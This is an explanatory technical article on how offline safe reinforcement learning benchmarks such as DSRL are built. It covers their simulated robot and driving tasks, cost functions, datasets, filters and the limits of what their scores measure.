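# Offline safe reinforcement learning benchmarks: how they are built and what they measure

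## What is offline safe reinforcement learning, and what does a benchmark for it contain?

Offline safe reinforcement learning trains a control policy from a fixed set of recordings to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a separately counted safety cost under a limit. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next, and reinforcement learning (RL) usually trains one by trial, error and reward. The offline safe version combines two older lines of work, adding a limit on harm from safe RL and removing the trial and error as in offline RL. Shared benchmarks for the combined problem are recent. DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) covers 38 simulated tasks. Liu, Guo and colleagues released it with *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and published the journal version under the same title (2024).

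### A car, its goals and its hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots. In one of its tasks, a small car with two driven wheels and a free-rolling third has to reach a goal circle on a cluttered floor. When it arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. The car earns reward for reaching a goal and smaller amounts for moving towards it. The floor also has circular hazards that the car can drive through, but each time step inside one adds 1 to its cost. The simulator reshuffles the layout at the start of every episode, so memorising a route doesn't help.

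A trajectory, τ, is the ordered record of states, actions, rewards and costs from one complete run. Its rewards add up to the return, R(τ), and its costs add up to the episodic cost, C(τ). In DSRL's version of the task, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and the episodic cost is the number of steps the car spends in hazards. The cost limit, κ, is the highest average episodic cost the designer will accept. With κ = 20, the car may spend an average of up to 2% of a full-length episode in hazards.

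The formal model behind this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution of starting states, a reward function and a cost function that never goes below zero. Liu and colleagues write the problem as:

maximise over π: E[R(τ)], subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

π is the policy, and both expectations are over the trajectories π produces. The constraint therefore applies to an average. A car that spends 40 steps in hazards in half its episodes and none in the other half averages 20 steps per episode, which exactly meets a limit of 20.

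Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each hazard step would be simpler than using a constraint, but the right penalty is hard to choose. The release post for the suite, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving remains profitable. Ray and colleagues point out that no formula converts a safety requirement into the penalty that would produce it. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With a constraint, the designer chooses the acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises or lowers the fine until the car meets it.

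The choice of κ therefore reflects a person's preference about caution. Safety Gym reports costs at every step but sets no limit, because Ray and colleagues think the designer should choose it. They defend using a hard limit by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further brings no useful gain. This argument fits a legal speed limit fairly well, but it is less convincing for steps inside a danger zone, where fewer is plausibly always better.

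### Learning from recordings alone

Adjusting a fine until the collision rate is right requires repeatedly driving and counting collisions, which is harmless in a simulator. Tucker and Levine (2020), in *Tackling Open Challenges in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call such trial and error prohibitive in settings such as healthcare and autonomous driving. Offline RL avoids it by giving the learner a fixed dataset of recorded steps and not letting it act in the environment until training is over. The recordings come from one or more behaviour policies, which are usually unknown. The CMDP objective stays the same, but the learner must estimate both the return and the cost of its own policy from other drivers' runs.

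The main difficulty is distribution shift. A newly trained policy chooses different actions from the recorded drivers, so it reaches situations that the recordings cover thinly or not at all. Many RL algorithms learn a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward (or cost) of taking a given action in a given state. If every recorded driver steered left around a certain cluster of hazards, the Q-function's estimate for steering right is an extrapolation. An online learner with a mistaken estimate would try steering right, observe the result and correct the estimate. An offline learner cannot do this, and because it searches for the action with the best estimate, it tends to choose actions whose estimates are too favourable. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which leading algorithms, trained only on an expert's trajectories, produced Q-values that diverged.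 A common remedy is to keep the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour.

An error in estimated cost does more damage than an equal error in estimated return. If every estimate of a policy's return is off by at most e, picking the policy with the highest estimate loses at most 2e of return. Errors in cost have no such bound. Suppose the cost limit κ is 20 and the estimated episodic cost is wrong by 6. A policy with a true cost of 24 may be estimated at 18, so the learner accepts an unsafe policy. A policy with a true cost of 18 may be estimated at 24, so the learner rejects it for a more cautious one, perhaps one that hardly moves the car from its starting point. The return lost this way depends on the task and can be far larger than the error. The asymmetry comes partly from the hard limit, which classes a car with an average cost of 19 as safe and one with 21 as unsafe, although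 the second is scarcely more dangerous.

Liu and colleagues attribute the erratic scores of Q-function methods on DSRL to this mechanism. One such method, CPQ (constraints penalised Q-learning), averaged more than twelve times the cost limit on the harder of two tasks in which a car must press buttons. On the driving tasks, both its cost and its reward were close to zero. The explanation fits this pattern, but it is inferred from the scores rather than from measured errors in the cost estimates. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who propose a different kind of learner in *SaFormer*, also count poor estimates of long-term cost among the main obstacles to learning safe policies offline.

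### Behaviour cloning

The simplest learner, behaviour cloning (BC), makes no such estimates. It uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the action that the recorded driver took in each state. It doesn't use reward or cost, so the resulting policy is about as careful as the drivers it copies.

DSRL includes two versions of behavioural cloning (BC) that differ only in their training data. BC-All learns from every trajectory, and BC-Safe learns only from those whose episodic cost is within the limit. Over the 21 tasks that DSRL takes from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, BC-All's average cost was about three times the limit and BC-Safe's was about three quarters of it. BC-Safe also earned roughly a quarter less reward on the benchmark's normalised scale.

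Given one recorded trip from A to B and another from B to C, a good offline learner can work out how to get from A to C. Fu and colleagues call this skill stitching, and plain cloning has no mechanism for finding such combinations. Cloning also does poorly where the recorded drivers were mediocre. BC-Safe applies the cost limit κ only by filtering the data, so each new κ requires selecting trajectories again and retraining, and a low κ leaves few trajectories to copy. BC-Safe is still a useful baseline, because a more elaborate method that cannot beat it has shown little benefit from estimating costs.

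### The four parts of a benchmark

To compare learners fairly, a benchmark fixes the environment, cost function, dataset and evaluation protocol. Liu and colleagues set these as follows for the easier of DSRL's two car-goal tasks.

| Part | What it fixes | Car-goal task in DSRL |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Robot, layouts, physics, reward and episode length | Car, goals and hazards; random layout; at most 1,000 steps |
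| Cost function | Which events count as unsafe, and how heavily | 1 for each step inside a hazard |
| Dataset | The behaviour that the learner can study | 1,671 trajectories, with episodic costs up to about 120 |
| Evaluation protocol | Cost limits, random seeds, test episodes and scoring | Limits of 20, 40 and 80; three seeds; 20 test episodes for each combination |

The learner trains only on the dataset, but the finished policy is tested in the simulator and scored according to the benchmark's protocol. Fu and colleagues explain this compromise by noting that a new policy takes actions nobody recorded, so researchers cannot tell directly from a log of real events how it would have performed. They would have to run it on the real system, which other groups could not easily repeat, or estimate its performance statistically from the log. Fu and colleagues considered such estimates too unreliable,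 citing a 2017 contest on placing advertisements where the estimates varied so much, despite an exceptionally large dataset, that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

Small differences in any of these parts can change a result. In *Minari*, a paper on a software library for RL datasets, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) warn that a different time limit or simulator version is enough to make scores incomparable, and that the mismatch can't be detected from the recorded data alone. In DSRL, two of the simulators have a task in which a car drives in a circle, with definitions that Liu and colleagues call almost identical. BC-Safe and CPQ both stayed within the cost limit in BulletSafetyGym, where an episode has 300 steps. In the easier Safety-Gymnasium version, which has 500 steps, both exceeded it, CPQ by a factor of more than two. Liu and colleagues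 attribute the gap to the longer episodes and the shorter simulated time per step. Claims that a method is safe on the circle task therefore need to name the simulator.

### From Safety Gym and D4RL to DSRL

Safety Gym supplied environments and cost functions but no recorded data, since its agents were meant to gather their own experience. It has 18 constrained tasks, plus nine without hazards for checking that an algorithm can learn the task at all. Ray and colleagues recommend three measures, one of which is the average cost per step over the whole of training. This measure has no offline counterpart, because an offline learner does not act during training.

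In 2020, Fu and colleagues released D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets for offline RL. Earlier offline studies had mostly reused logs from online training runs, without a common protocol. D4RL added data from human demonstrators and hand-written controllers, and paired each dataset, typically about a million steps long, with a simulator for testing. Younis and colleagues still describe it as the default benchmark for offline RL, although its datasets depend on software that is no longer maintained. D4RL scores only reward and contains no safety costs or limits.

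Researchers who wanted both had to make their own data. For SaFormer, Zhang and colleagues took D4RL recordings of three simulated walking and hopping robots and relabelled them with costs. The cost at each step was the total torque applied to the joints, a stand-in for motor wear, and the cost limits were percentiles of the episodic costs in the data. This method takes little effort and works on any existing recordings, but the recordings may not differ much in the new cost. In one HalfCheetah dataset, the 10th percentile was 4,490 and the median was 4,526. About 40% of the runs therefore had costs within 1% of each other, and a learner could find little in them about how to reduce motor wear.

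Zhang and colleagues chose relabelling because they objected to how earlier studies built their datasets, which was to mix runs from one policy trained with a constraint and one trained without it. The costs in such data form two widely separated peaks, so safe runs are easy to pick out and plain behaviour cloning can solve the task. The learner can pick up only the single limit that the safe policy obeyed. Building the dataset also requires already having a safe policy.

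When each paper used its own data, readers could not tell whether a better result came from a better algorithm or an easier dataset. DSRL is a shared benchmark made up of three software packages. FSRL (Fast Safe RL) trains expert policies in the simulators under many cost limits and records their runs. The second package, also named DSRL, stores the resulting datasets, which contain more than 75,000 trajectories. Its interface is modelled on D4RL's, with an added entry for costs. OSRL (Offline Safe RL) implements the offline learners and includes the scripts that test them.

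Training experts under many limits spreads the recordings over a range of costs, which largely resolves the complaint about two peaks. The complaint about needing a safe policy beforehand still applies to most of the suite, because Liu and colleagues had to train safe policies by trial and error to produce the data, and offline learning is meant to avoid that step.

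## Which tasks and safety costs do the suites use?

DSRL's 38 tasks come from three sets of simulated environments. Sixteen navigation tasks and five tasks in which a robot moves under a speed limit are from Safety-Gymnasium, eight shorter tasks are from BulletSafetyGym, and nine are from the driving simulator MetaDrive. In every task, the cost depends on where the agent goes, how fast it moves or what it touches.

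| Tasks | Numbers observed / controlled per step | What earns reward | What adds cost | Maximum steps | Highest recorded episodic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium Goal, Button, Push (12) | 60–88 / 2 | Approaching and reaching targets | Entering hazards; in some tasks, touching objects | 1,000 | 100–300 |
| Safety-Gymnasium Circle (4) | 28–40 / 2 | Fast travel along a circle | Being outside boundary walls | 500 | 200–400 |
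| Safety-Gymnasium Velocity (5) | 8–27 / 2–8 | Fast forward movement | 1 per step above a speed threshold | 1,000 | 200–300 |
| BulletSafetyGym Run (4) | 7–33 / 2–8 | Crossing the map | Not itemised in DSRL's paper | 100–200 | 40–150 |
| BulletSafetyGym Circle (4) | 8–34 / 2–8 | Almost as in Safety-Gymnasium | Almost as in Safety-Gymnasium | 200–500 | 80–200 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 261 / 2 | Progress along the road | Collision, leaving the road, speeding | 1,000 | 50–85 |

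The ranges of sizes, lengths and costs come from the dataset documentation of Liu and colleagues.

### Safety-Gymnasium

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and enlarged Safety Gym. It added robots and tasks, and it replaced the software that connected Safety Gym to the physics engine MuJoCo. That software had lost support after 2021. DSRL's 16 navigation tasks combine four tasks with two robots (the car and a simpler one called Point) and two difficulty levels. In Goal, the robot drives to one goal position after another. In Push, it moves a box to each goal position, and in Button, it must touch whichever button is lit.

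The robot receives a list of numbers instead of a camera image. For the Goal task, Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* specifies 16 range readings for each type of object (goal, hazards and vases), with a range of 3 units. The car receives these 48 numbers plus 24 about its own body and motion, 72 in total, and responds with two control numbers.

The easier level of Goal has eight hazards and one vase, and hitting the vase incurs no cost. The harder level has ten hazards and ten vases, and touching a vase or making it move also incurs a cost. The simulator scatters the objects over a larger area on this level, 4 by 4 units instead of 3 by 3, so the hazards are slightly sparser and the extra difficulty comes from the vases. Ji and colleagues' obstacles also include pillars, which are large fixed cylinders, and "gremlins", which are moving objects.

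Circle has a different reward. By the formula in Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle*, which simplifies to the following, the robot earns at each step:

reward = v / (1 + |r − r₀|)

v is the robot's speed around the centre, r its distance from the centre and r₀ the radius of the circle. A robot exactly on the circle receives its full speed as reward, and one half a unit off receives two thirds of it. Boundary walls, two on the easier level and four on the harder one, cut across the circle, so a robot that follows the whole circle breaks the safety rule on every lap by going outside them. The recorded totals imply that a cost applies at every step spent outside, although Ji and colleagues describe it as applying when the robot crosses a wall from inside to outside. The highest total for the car on the harder level is about 400 in 500 steps, but a robot that has to come back in before it can cross again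 could make at most 250 crossings.

In the five Velocity tasks, which have no obstacles, a simulated ant, cheetah, hopper, swimmer or walker applies torques to its joints and earns reward for moving forward fast. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* defines the cost as 1 for each step on which the robot's speed exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and can end early if the robot falls over.

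Reward and safety conflict in all of these tasks, though not equally. Ji and colleagues trained PPO, a standard RL algorithm, online without any constraint and reported its costs relative to a limit of 25. For the car, those costs convert to about 60 of 1,000 steps in hazards in the easier Goal task and about 210 of 500 steps outside the walls in the easier Circle task. The simulated cheetah exceeded its speed limit for about 920 of 1,000 steps. A version of PPO that adjusts a penalty to meet the cost limit reduced cost in the Velocity tasks by 98% and reward by 45%.

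### BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive

BulletSafetyGym is a variant of Safety Gym with more robots and tasks, built on a different physics engine, PyBullet (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*). DSRL uses two of its tasks, Run and Circle, each with four choices of robot (ball, car, drone and ant). Circle is close to the version just described. In Run, the robot moves quickly across the map. Safety-Gymnasium also has a task called Run, which DSRL leaves out. In that task, the robot starts in a random direction at a set speed and has to reach the opposite side.

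Liu and colleagues do not state which events add cost in Run, so a reader has to check the simulator's code to learn what an episodic cost of 40 means there. For the car, 40 is roughly the highest cost of any recorded run and also the loosest limit that DSRL sets for this family, so at that limit the constraint excludes almost nothing. BC-All, which does not take cost into account, averaged a third of the limit on this task over all three settings.

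MetaDrive simulates road traffic. Its nine tasks combine three levels of road difficulty with sparse, medium or dense traffic. The policy receives 261 numbers about the car and its surroundings, and controls the steering and the accelerator or brake. Cost comes from collisions, leaving the road and speeding. Liu and colleagues do not state how much cost each one adds, so an episodic cost of 20 could result from several quite different drives. DSRL installs MetaDrive from a separate code repository, while the other two simulators come with the package, so anyone comparing scores across papers has to check which version each paper used.

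### One episode, step by step

The easier Goal task shows how single steps add up to the two totals. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example*, the reward for each step is the previous distance to the goal minus the current distance, multiplied by a weight, plus a bonus if the robot has reached the goal. We assume that the weight and the bonus are both 1, and that the car reaches a goal when it comes within 0.3 units of the centre.

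A car that moves from 1.5 to 1.476 units from the goal in one step earns a reward of 1.5 − 1.476 = 0.024. Its cost for that step is 0 in the open and 1 inside a hazard. The reward is the same in both cases because the simulator reports reward and cost separately.

When the distance rewards over a leg are added up, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving the first distance minus the last. The car earns 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 for distance whichever route it takes, and 2.2 with the bonus. A detour around a hazard doesn't reduce the reward for the leg, but it uses up more of the episode's 1,000 steps.

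Suppose that every leg is like this one and takes 50 steps in a straight line, and that a hazard lies across half of the legs. A direct driver spends 8 steps in each hazard. It completes 20 legs, for a return of 20 × 2.2 = 44 and an episodic cost of 10 × 8 = 80. A careful driver goes around the hazards, so each blocked leg takes 60 steps. It completes 18 legs with ten steps to spare, for an episodic cost of 0 and a return of just under 40, about a tenth less than the direct driver's. With κ = 20, a policy could cut through two or three blocked legs per episode on average and recover a little of the lost return.

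DSRL defines both totals as undiscounted sums, so a hazard step near the end of the episode counts as much as one at the start. Many training algorithms use discounted sums, in which later steps count for less. Ji and colleagues also define their constraint with a discounted sum, although an operator who cares about total exposure would presumably want the undiscounted one.

### Severity

A Velocity robot incurs the same cost at 1% over the speed threshold as at twice the threshold. Above the threshold, going faster earns more reward at no extra cost, so a policy that is allowed 20 steps of speeding does best to use them at full speed. Hazards have a similar defect. A car incurs the same cost per step at the edge of a hazard as in the centre, so it can reduce its total cost by crossing quickly. The direct driver in the example would halve its cost by doubling its speed inside the hazards,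 though most people would consider that less careful driving.

Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* recommends such all-or-nothing costs because they are easier to specify. The designer only has to say which event counts, and the limit is then the share of the episode during which that event is allowed. With a graded cost, the designer would also have to decide how much worse the centre of a hazard is than its edge, and a limit on the total would be harder to interpret. Binary costs are a reasonable choice for comparing algorithms on a simple constraint, but they cannot show whether a policy avoids serious violations more strictly than slight ones.

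More finely graded costs in the simulator would not be enough to change this, because some learning methods discard the gradations. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) train a policy on DSRL to respect a constraint at every step instead of on average. To do so, they replace the recorded cost with −1 where it is zero and with 25 where it is positive. Their method would therefore treat a collision the same as a brief spell of speeding, even if the collision's recorded cost were ten times as high.

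### One total for several hazards

Constrained RL allows any number of cost functions, each with its own limit, as Ray and colleagues describe, but DSRL's datasets have only one cost number per step. This number combines collisions, road departures and speeding in MetaDrive, and hazards and vases in the harder Goal task.

A learner can therefore trade one kind of harm for another. If each event added 1, a drive with 20 steps of speeding would have the same total cost as one with 17 steps of speeding, two collisions and one departure from the road. An operator who wanted no collisions but would tolerate some speeding could not express this through a single κ. A learner that sees only the summed cost in the dataset cannot tell from it which event occurred. If the limit is tightened, the policy may meet it by reducing whichever kind of event is easiest to reduce.

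### Luck in the layout

In Goal, Button and Push, the simulator draws a new layout for every episode. Some layouts leave a clear path from the robot to the goal, so even a reckless policy finishes with a high return and no cost. Liu and colleagues call such starts "lucky" and find evidence of them in the data. In the Velocity and BulletSafetyGym tasks, which involve little randomness, the best recorded returns rise with episodic cost. This trend is unclear in Goal, Button and Push. MetaDrive also randomises the map and surrounding traffic, but most of its tasks show the trend.

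Reward and safety still conflict in the random tasks. Liu and colleagues see this in the training curves of their expert policies, which average over many episodes. A single trajectory, however, reflects both the driver's skill and the difficulty of its layout. If the direct driver from the example met no blocked legs, its trajectory would have a return of 44 and a cost of 0, better than the careful driver's in an episode where half the legs are blocked. A learner that imitates the best-looking safe trajectories may then copy the wrong driver. BC-Safe is open to this error because it selects trajectories by their episodic cost alone.

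Randomness seems to make results less stable for online learners too. Ji and colleagues compared eight algorithms that train under a constraint. Their costs ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 times the limit on the hopper's Velocity task, and from 0.4 to 5.5 times the limit on the easier Button task for the car. Ji and colleagues link this difference to the randomness of the navigation tasks. Button also differs from Velocity in its robot, reward and obstacles, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness.

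### Two versions of Circle

Circle exists in both Safety-Gymnasium and BulletSafetyGym, which makes it the nearest thing in DSRL to a controlled comparison of task design. Four of the seven algorithms that Liu and colleagues tested exceeded the cost limit in every version. The other three were BC-Safe, CPQ and CDT (constrained decision transformer), a sequence model that receives the desired cost as an input. Their average costs, as multiples of the limit, were:

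| Simulator and robot | Steps | Numbers observed | BC-Safe | CDT | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, Point, easier | 500 | 28 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, Point, harder | 500 | 28 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 3.58 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, car, easier | 500 | 40 | 1.38 | 1.73 | 2.29 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, car, harder | 500 | 40 | 3.38 | 2.53 | 2.69 |
| BulletSafetyGym, ball | 200 | 8 | 0.65 | 1.07 | 0.76 |
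| BulletSafetyGym, car | 300 | 8 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| BulletSafetyGym, drone | 300 | 18 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 1.28 |
| BulletSafetyGym, ant | 500 | 34 | 0.96 | 1.78 | 0.00 |

These three algorithms stayed within the limit in nine of twelve cases in BulletSafetyGym and four of twelve in Safety-Gymnasium. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter time steps, which is plausible. Over more steps, a policy has more chances to drift from the situations in its data. With shorter steps, the same excursion beyond a wall also takes more steps and so incurs more cost.

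Their experiments do not test this explanation, and their scores fit it only partly. Point and the car have the same episode length in Safety-Gymnasium, yet on the easier level all three algorithms kept Point within the limit and none did so with the car. The ant's episodes in BulletSafetyGym are as long as those of Safety-Gymnasium's Circle tasks. With the ant, CDT went well over the limit, as the explanation would predict, but BC-Safe stayed just inside it. CPQ incurred no cost with the ant but also earned a normalised reward of zero, so its result is little evidence either way.

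Although their task definitions are "almost identical", the two simulators also differ in their physics engines, recorded data and observations. A car observes 40 numbers in Safety-Gymnasium and eight in BulletSafetyGym. Liu and colleagues also trained most of the algorithms for twice as many steps on Safety-Gymnasium. The strictest setting allows cost on 3.3% of steps in BulletSafetyGym and 4% in Safety-Gymnasium, so a looser limit doesn't explain the car's better results in BulletSafetyGym. Testing whether episode length or step size explains them would require keeping the simulator, robot and walls the same, varying only one of those two factors, and recording new data for each variant.

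### Beyond robots and cars

All 38 tasks involve moving a body safely. None involves drug doses, chemical reactors or electricity grids, where dangers build up in other ways. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their environments cannot cover every form of constraint and omit, for example, considerations that arise when people and machines work together. DSRL is still used to test new methods, as in the work of Keswani and colleagues.

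*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) expands the test conditions more than the range of tasks. DSRL tests a policy in the same simulator that produced its data, whereas *RobustRLlib* disturbs the policy's observations, its actions, the physics, the rewards and costs, or the timing of control. Its 273 configurations include humanoid robots and robots that follow language instructions. On average, methods designed for robustness did better than standard ones, but both groups became much worse as the disturbances grew. The library has separate tracks for learning from fixed data and for learning under cost limits. The robust methods in the cost-limit track learn online, so these tests do not show how an offline safe policy would cope with the same disturbances.

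PowerZooJax's *reward cost split* documents a power-system simulator that reports voltage violations, thermal overloads of equipment and shortfalls in reserve capacity as separate named costs. A researcher can choose which of them to constrain, and can pass a single cost to algorithms that accept only one. The separate costs preserve the kind of breakdown that is lost in DSRL's MetaDrive tasks, which report only a total. A simulator supplies only the environment and the cost function, but an offline benchmark also needs trajectories recorded in that environment, with enough variety in each cost for a learner to find out how to reduce one without raising another.

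## How are the datasets made, and what do they leave out?

Liu and colleagues recorded most of DSRL's data from policies that were still in training. For each task, they trained several online safe RL algorithms in the simulator, varied the cost limit as they went, and pooled the runs. They then discarded many runs whose cost and return were close to those of others. The resulting datasets cover a wide range of outcomes, but not in the proportions that any single policy would produce.

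### From training runs to a dataset

FSRL, the package that trains the recorded drivers, contains seven algorithms. Four add a cost penalty, weighted by an adjustable Lagrange multiplier, to a standard RL method. The other three (CPO, FOCOPS and CVPO) build the cost limit into the policy update.

Liu and colleagues change the cost limit gradually during training. If the limit falls from 100 to 10, for example, the policy becomes more cautious as it trains, and the recordings include its behavior at many levels of caution. They also vary the algorithm and its training settings.

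Liu and colleagues deliberately keep the policies noisy. Each policy draws its actions at random from a bell curve around a mean action, and the curve normally narrows during training. They stop its standard deviation from falling below e⁻², or about 0.14, because a policy whose behaviour settled too early might not adapt when the cost limit changed. The noise also makes the runs more varied, but it causes some of the recorded cost. For example, a simulated cheetah running just under its speed threshold will sometimes cross it by accident.

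MetaDrive's data have a partly different origin. The recorded cars use the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of hand-written rules for following other traffic, and Liu and colleagues varied the settings that control how aggressively the cars drive.

| Tasks | Datasets | Trajectories | Smallest dataset | Largest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium Goal, Button, Push, Circle | 16 | 40,310 | 895 | 4,407 |
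| Safety-Gymnasium Velocity | 5 | 11,399 | 1,686 | 2,729 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | 15,384 | 651 | 5,728 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The counts for the 38 tasks add up to 76,093 trajectories, or about 2,000 per task. The figures in Liu and colleagues' overview add up to 75,207, because its figure for BulletSafetyGym is 886 lower than the sum of the eight datasets. One of those eight has exactly 886 trajectories. Episodes differ in length, so the amount of recorded experience varies more than the number of trajectories. The car's harder Push task has up to 4.4 million recorded steps, while the ball's Run task has at most 94,000.

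### Reading a cost-reward plot

Liu and colleagues describe each dataset with a cost-reward plot, a scatter plot that shows each trajectory's episodic cost on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis. Trajectories in the upper left have high return and low cost, and those in the lower left are safe but have low return. Those in the upper right have high return but also high cost, and Liu and colleagues call them "tempting but risky opportunities". A cost limit is a vertical line on the plot, and BC-Safe trains only on the trajectories to its left.

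A wide scatter means the dataset contains many combinations of cost and return. The upper edge of the scatter shows the best recorded return at each level of cost. A tighter cost limit rules out much of the highest-return behaviour if this edge rises steeply, whereas a flat edge means that some low-cost runs achieved returns as high as the high-cost ones.

The upper edge of the plotted episodes can differ from the reward-cost frontier, which is the highest expected return that a policy can attain at each cost limit, because each point is a single episode and the frontier is based on averages over many. The two may be close in tasks with little randomness, such as Velocity, although noise and imperfect skill in the policies that collected the data could leave the edge too low. In Goal, Button and Push, every episode has a new layout, so lucky runs can push the edge too high.

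The direct driver from the Goal task earns a return of 44 by ignoring hazards. If the hazards happen to lie out of its way in one layout out of ten, and it spends 80 steps in hazards in each of the other nine, its average episodic cost is 72. On the plot, its runs would form two clusters at a return of 44, one at a cost of 0 and the other at 80. The driver would exceed a cost limit of 20 in nine episodes out of ten, but the cluster at 0 would still look like the best safe driving in the dataset.

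The lucky recordings show correct behavior, since the car should drive straight when the path is clear. The car's range readings show whether the path is clear, so a good learner could use these runs to learn when a detour is unnecessary. But a policy trained only on these runs has seen no examples of going around a hazard. When a hazard does appear, the policy has to extrapolate, and it may well drive straight on.

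DSRL supplies seven arrays for each task: observations, next observations, actions, rewards, costs and two markers for the end of an episode. None of them records which policy produced a run or which cost limit that policy was training under. Users of the datasets therefore cannot average over each expert's runs during training to separate skill from luck, as Liu and colleagues could. In a driving task, a run with a cost of 15 could have come from a policy training under a limit of 15, one training under a limit of 80 in an easy layout, or one still learning to steer.

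### What thinning changes

A policy may spend much of its training near its current limit, so the raw runs can cluster in a few parts of the cost-reward plot. Liu and colleagues use a density filter to remove runs from these crowded regions. They apply it during collection, because storing every run would take too much memory, and again after merging the data from different algorithms.

They reason that runs with different total costs or returns must be different runs, so filling the cost-return plot evenly guarantees some variety. They concede that some of the discarded runs may not have been redundant. Different runs can also have the same totals. For example, a car that passes a cluster of hazards on the left can finish with the same cost and return as one that passes it on the right. The filter treats these runs as near-duplicates, although a learner could use both.

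Thinning also changes how often each outcome appears. Suppose the direct driver records 1,000 episodes, of which 100 are lucky and have no cost, and 900 have a cost of 80. A filter that keeps at most 100 runs from each region of the plot leaves 100 of each. The driver's average recorded cost falls from 72 to 40, and the share of lucky runs rises from a tenth to a half. The size of this effect in DSRL depends on how crowded the raw data were, but the filter predictably makes rare outcomes a larger share of the dataset. This probably affects learners that judge whole runs by their totals the most. A learner that estimates cost step by step can partly correct for luck, because the sensor readings show when the path is clear.

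Logs from a single operator, such as a delivery company, would look quite different from DSRL's datasets, which contain many violations. The company's drivers have similar training and follow the same rules, so most of their runs would fall in one part of the plot, with few serious violations. In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) split every DSRL dataset at one of the benchmark's cost limits and found that more than half of the trajectories exceed the limit in 24 of the 38 datasets. The share of trajectories within the limit ranges from 19% in the easier Circle task for the Point robot to 87% in one of the MetaDrive tasks.

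Such data make it easier for a learner to recognise dangerous actions, because they include thousands of examples with recorded costs. The learner can also match a given cost limit by imitating complete runs that ended near it, since the dataset usually has some. Many of these runs come from policies that an algorithm was already training to stay within a limit, so that algorithm had done much of the balancing of reward and cost before offline learning began. A method can therefore score highly by selecting the right runs and copying them well, without finding any behaviour that is not in the dataset.

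The full datasets are a weaker test of whether a method can learn caution from a log with few violations, or become more careful than any of the recorded drivers. They also test little of how a policy would handle a cost limit that falls in a gap between two habitual driving styles, because thinning fills such gaps as far as the raw runs allow.

### Three filters for harder data

DSRL includes three further filters that let researchers make the datasets harder to learn from. The same settings always produce the same dataset. Because researchers can combine filters, Liu and colleagues count hundreds of possible datasets. They propose judging algorithms on safety, reward, generalisation to conditions missing from the data, and resistance to outliers, in that order of importance. Their main results use the full datasets and address safety and reward. The filters are meant to test generalisation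 and resistance to outliers, and they report the experiments with filters as averages over the BulletSafetyGym and Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

One filter varies the density of a dataset by keeping only a percentage of the trajectories. With more data, most algorithms incurred less cost. The amount of data most affected the safety of CPQ and BCQ-Lag, which both rely on estimated Q-functions. (BCQ-Lag adds an adjustable penalty to an existing offline RL method.) CDT, the sequence model, performed well even with sparse data. These results fit the view that errors in estimated cost are the main weakness of Q-function methods, since those estimates should get worse with less data.

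The partial discarding filter deletes every trajectory inside a chosen rectangle of the cost-reward plot. Liu and colleagues used it to make two kinds of dataset:

- The "tempting" dataset lacks the upper half of returns among runs in the lower half of the cost range. The best-paid runs that remain are all risky.
- The "low-reward" dataset lacks the upper half of returns among runs in the upper half of the cost range. The risky runs that remain earned little.

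On the BulletSafetyGym tasks, training on tempting data usually led to policies with high reward and high cost, while training on low-reward data tended to lower the cost. Much of this is to be expected from learners that imitate the highly rewarded behavior in their data. It still affects how scores should be interpreted, because an algorithm that has low cost on one dataset may have high cost once the high-reward, low-cost runs are removed, even though the simulator, the cost function and the cost limit are unchanged. Liu and colleagues suggest more research on how to choose data for safety, and *Certified Safety Curation* studies this on fifteen DSRL tasks.

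One of the controls in *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) is to pick the same number of trajectories at random, which separates the benefit of choosing trajectories well from the benefit of using a smaller dataset.

Liu and colleagues also suggest using the discarding filter to remove all runs within a range of costs, to see how an algorithm handles a limit it has no examples for. This would directly test whether a policy can interpolate between degrees of caution, but they don't try it in either of their two discarding experiments.

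The third filter adds outliers by changing the recorded cost of some high-cost trajectories to a value below the limit and raising their recorded return. Liu and colleagues compared datasets with outlier shares of 0, 1, 5 and 10%. Several algorithms got much worse as the share grew. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, for example, CPQ earned less reward and incurred more cost.

Liu and colleagues present these outliers as a model of lucky trajectories, but a lucky trajectory is an accurate record of a drive with nothing in the way. The altered trajectories show a car driving through hazards and falsely record a low total cost. The experiment therefore tests resistance to false records, such as those from a faulty sensor. An algorithm could pass this test and still draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate record of a drive through a clear layout.

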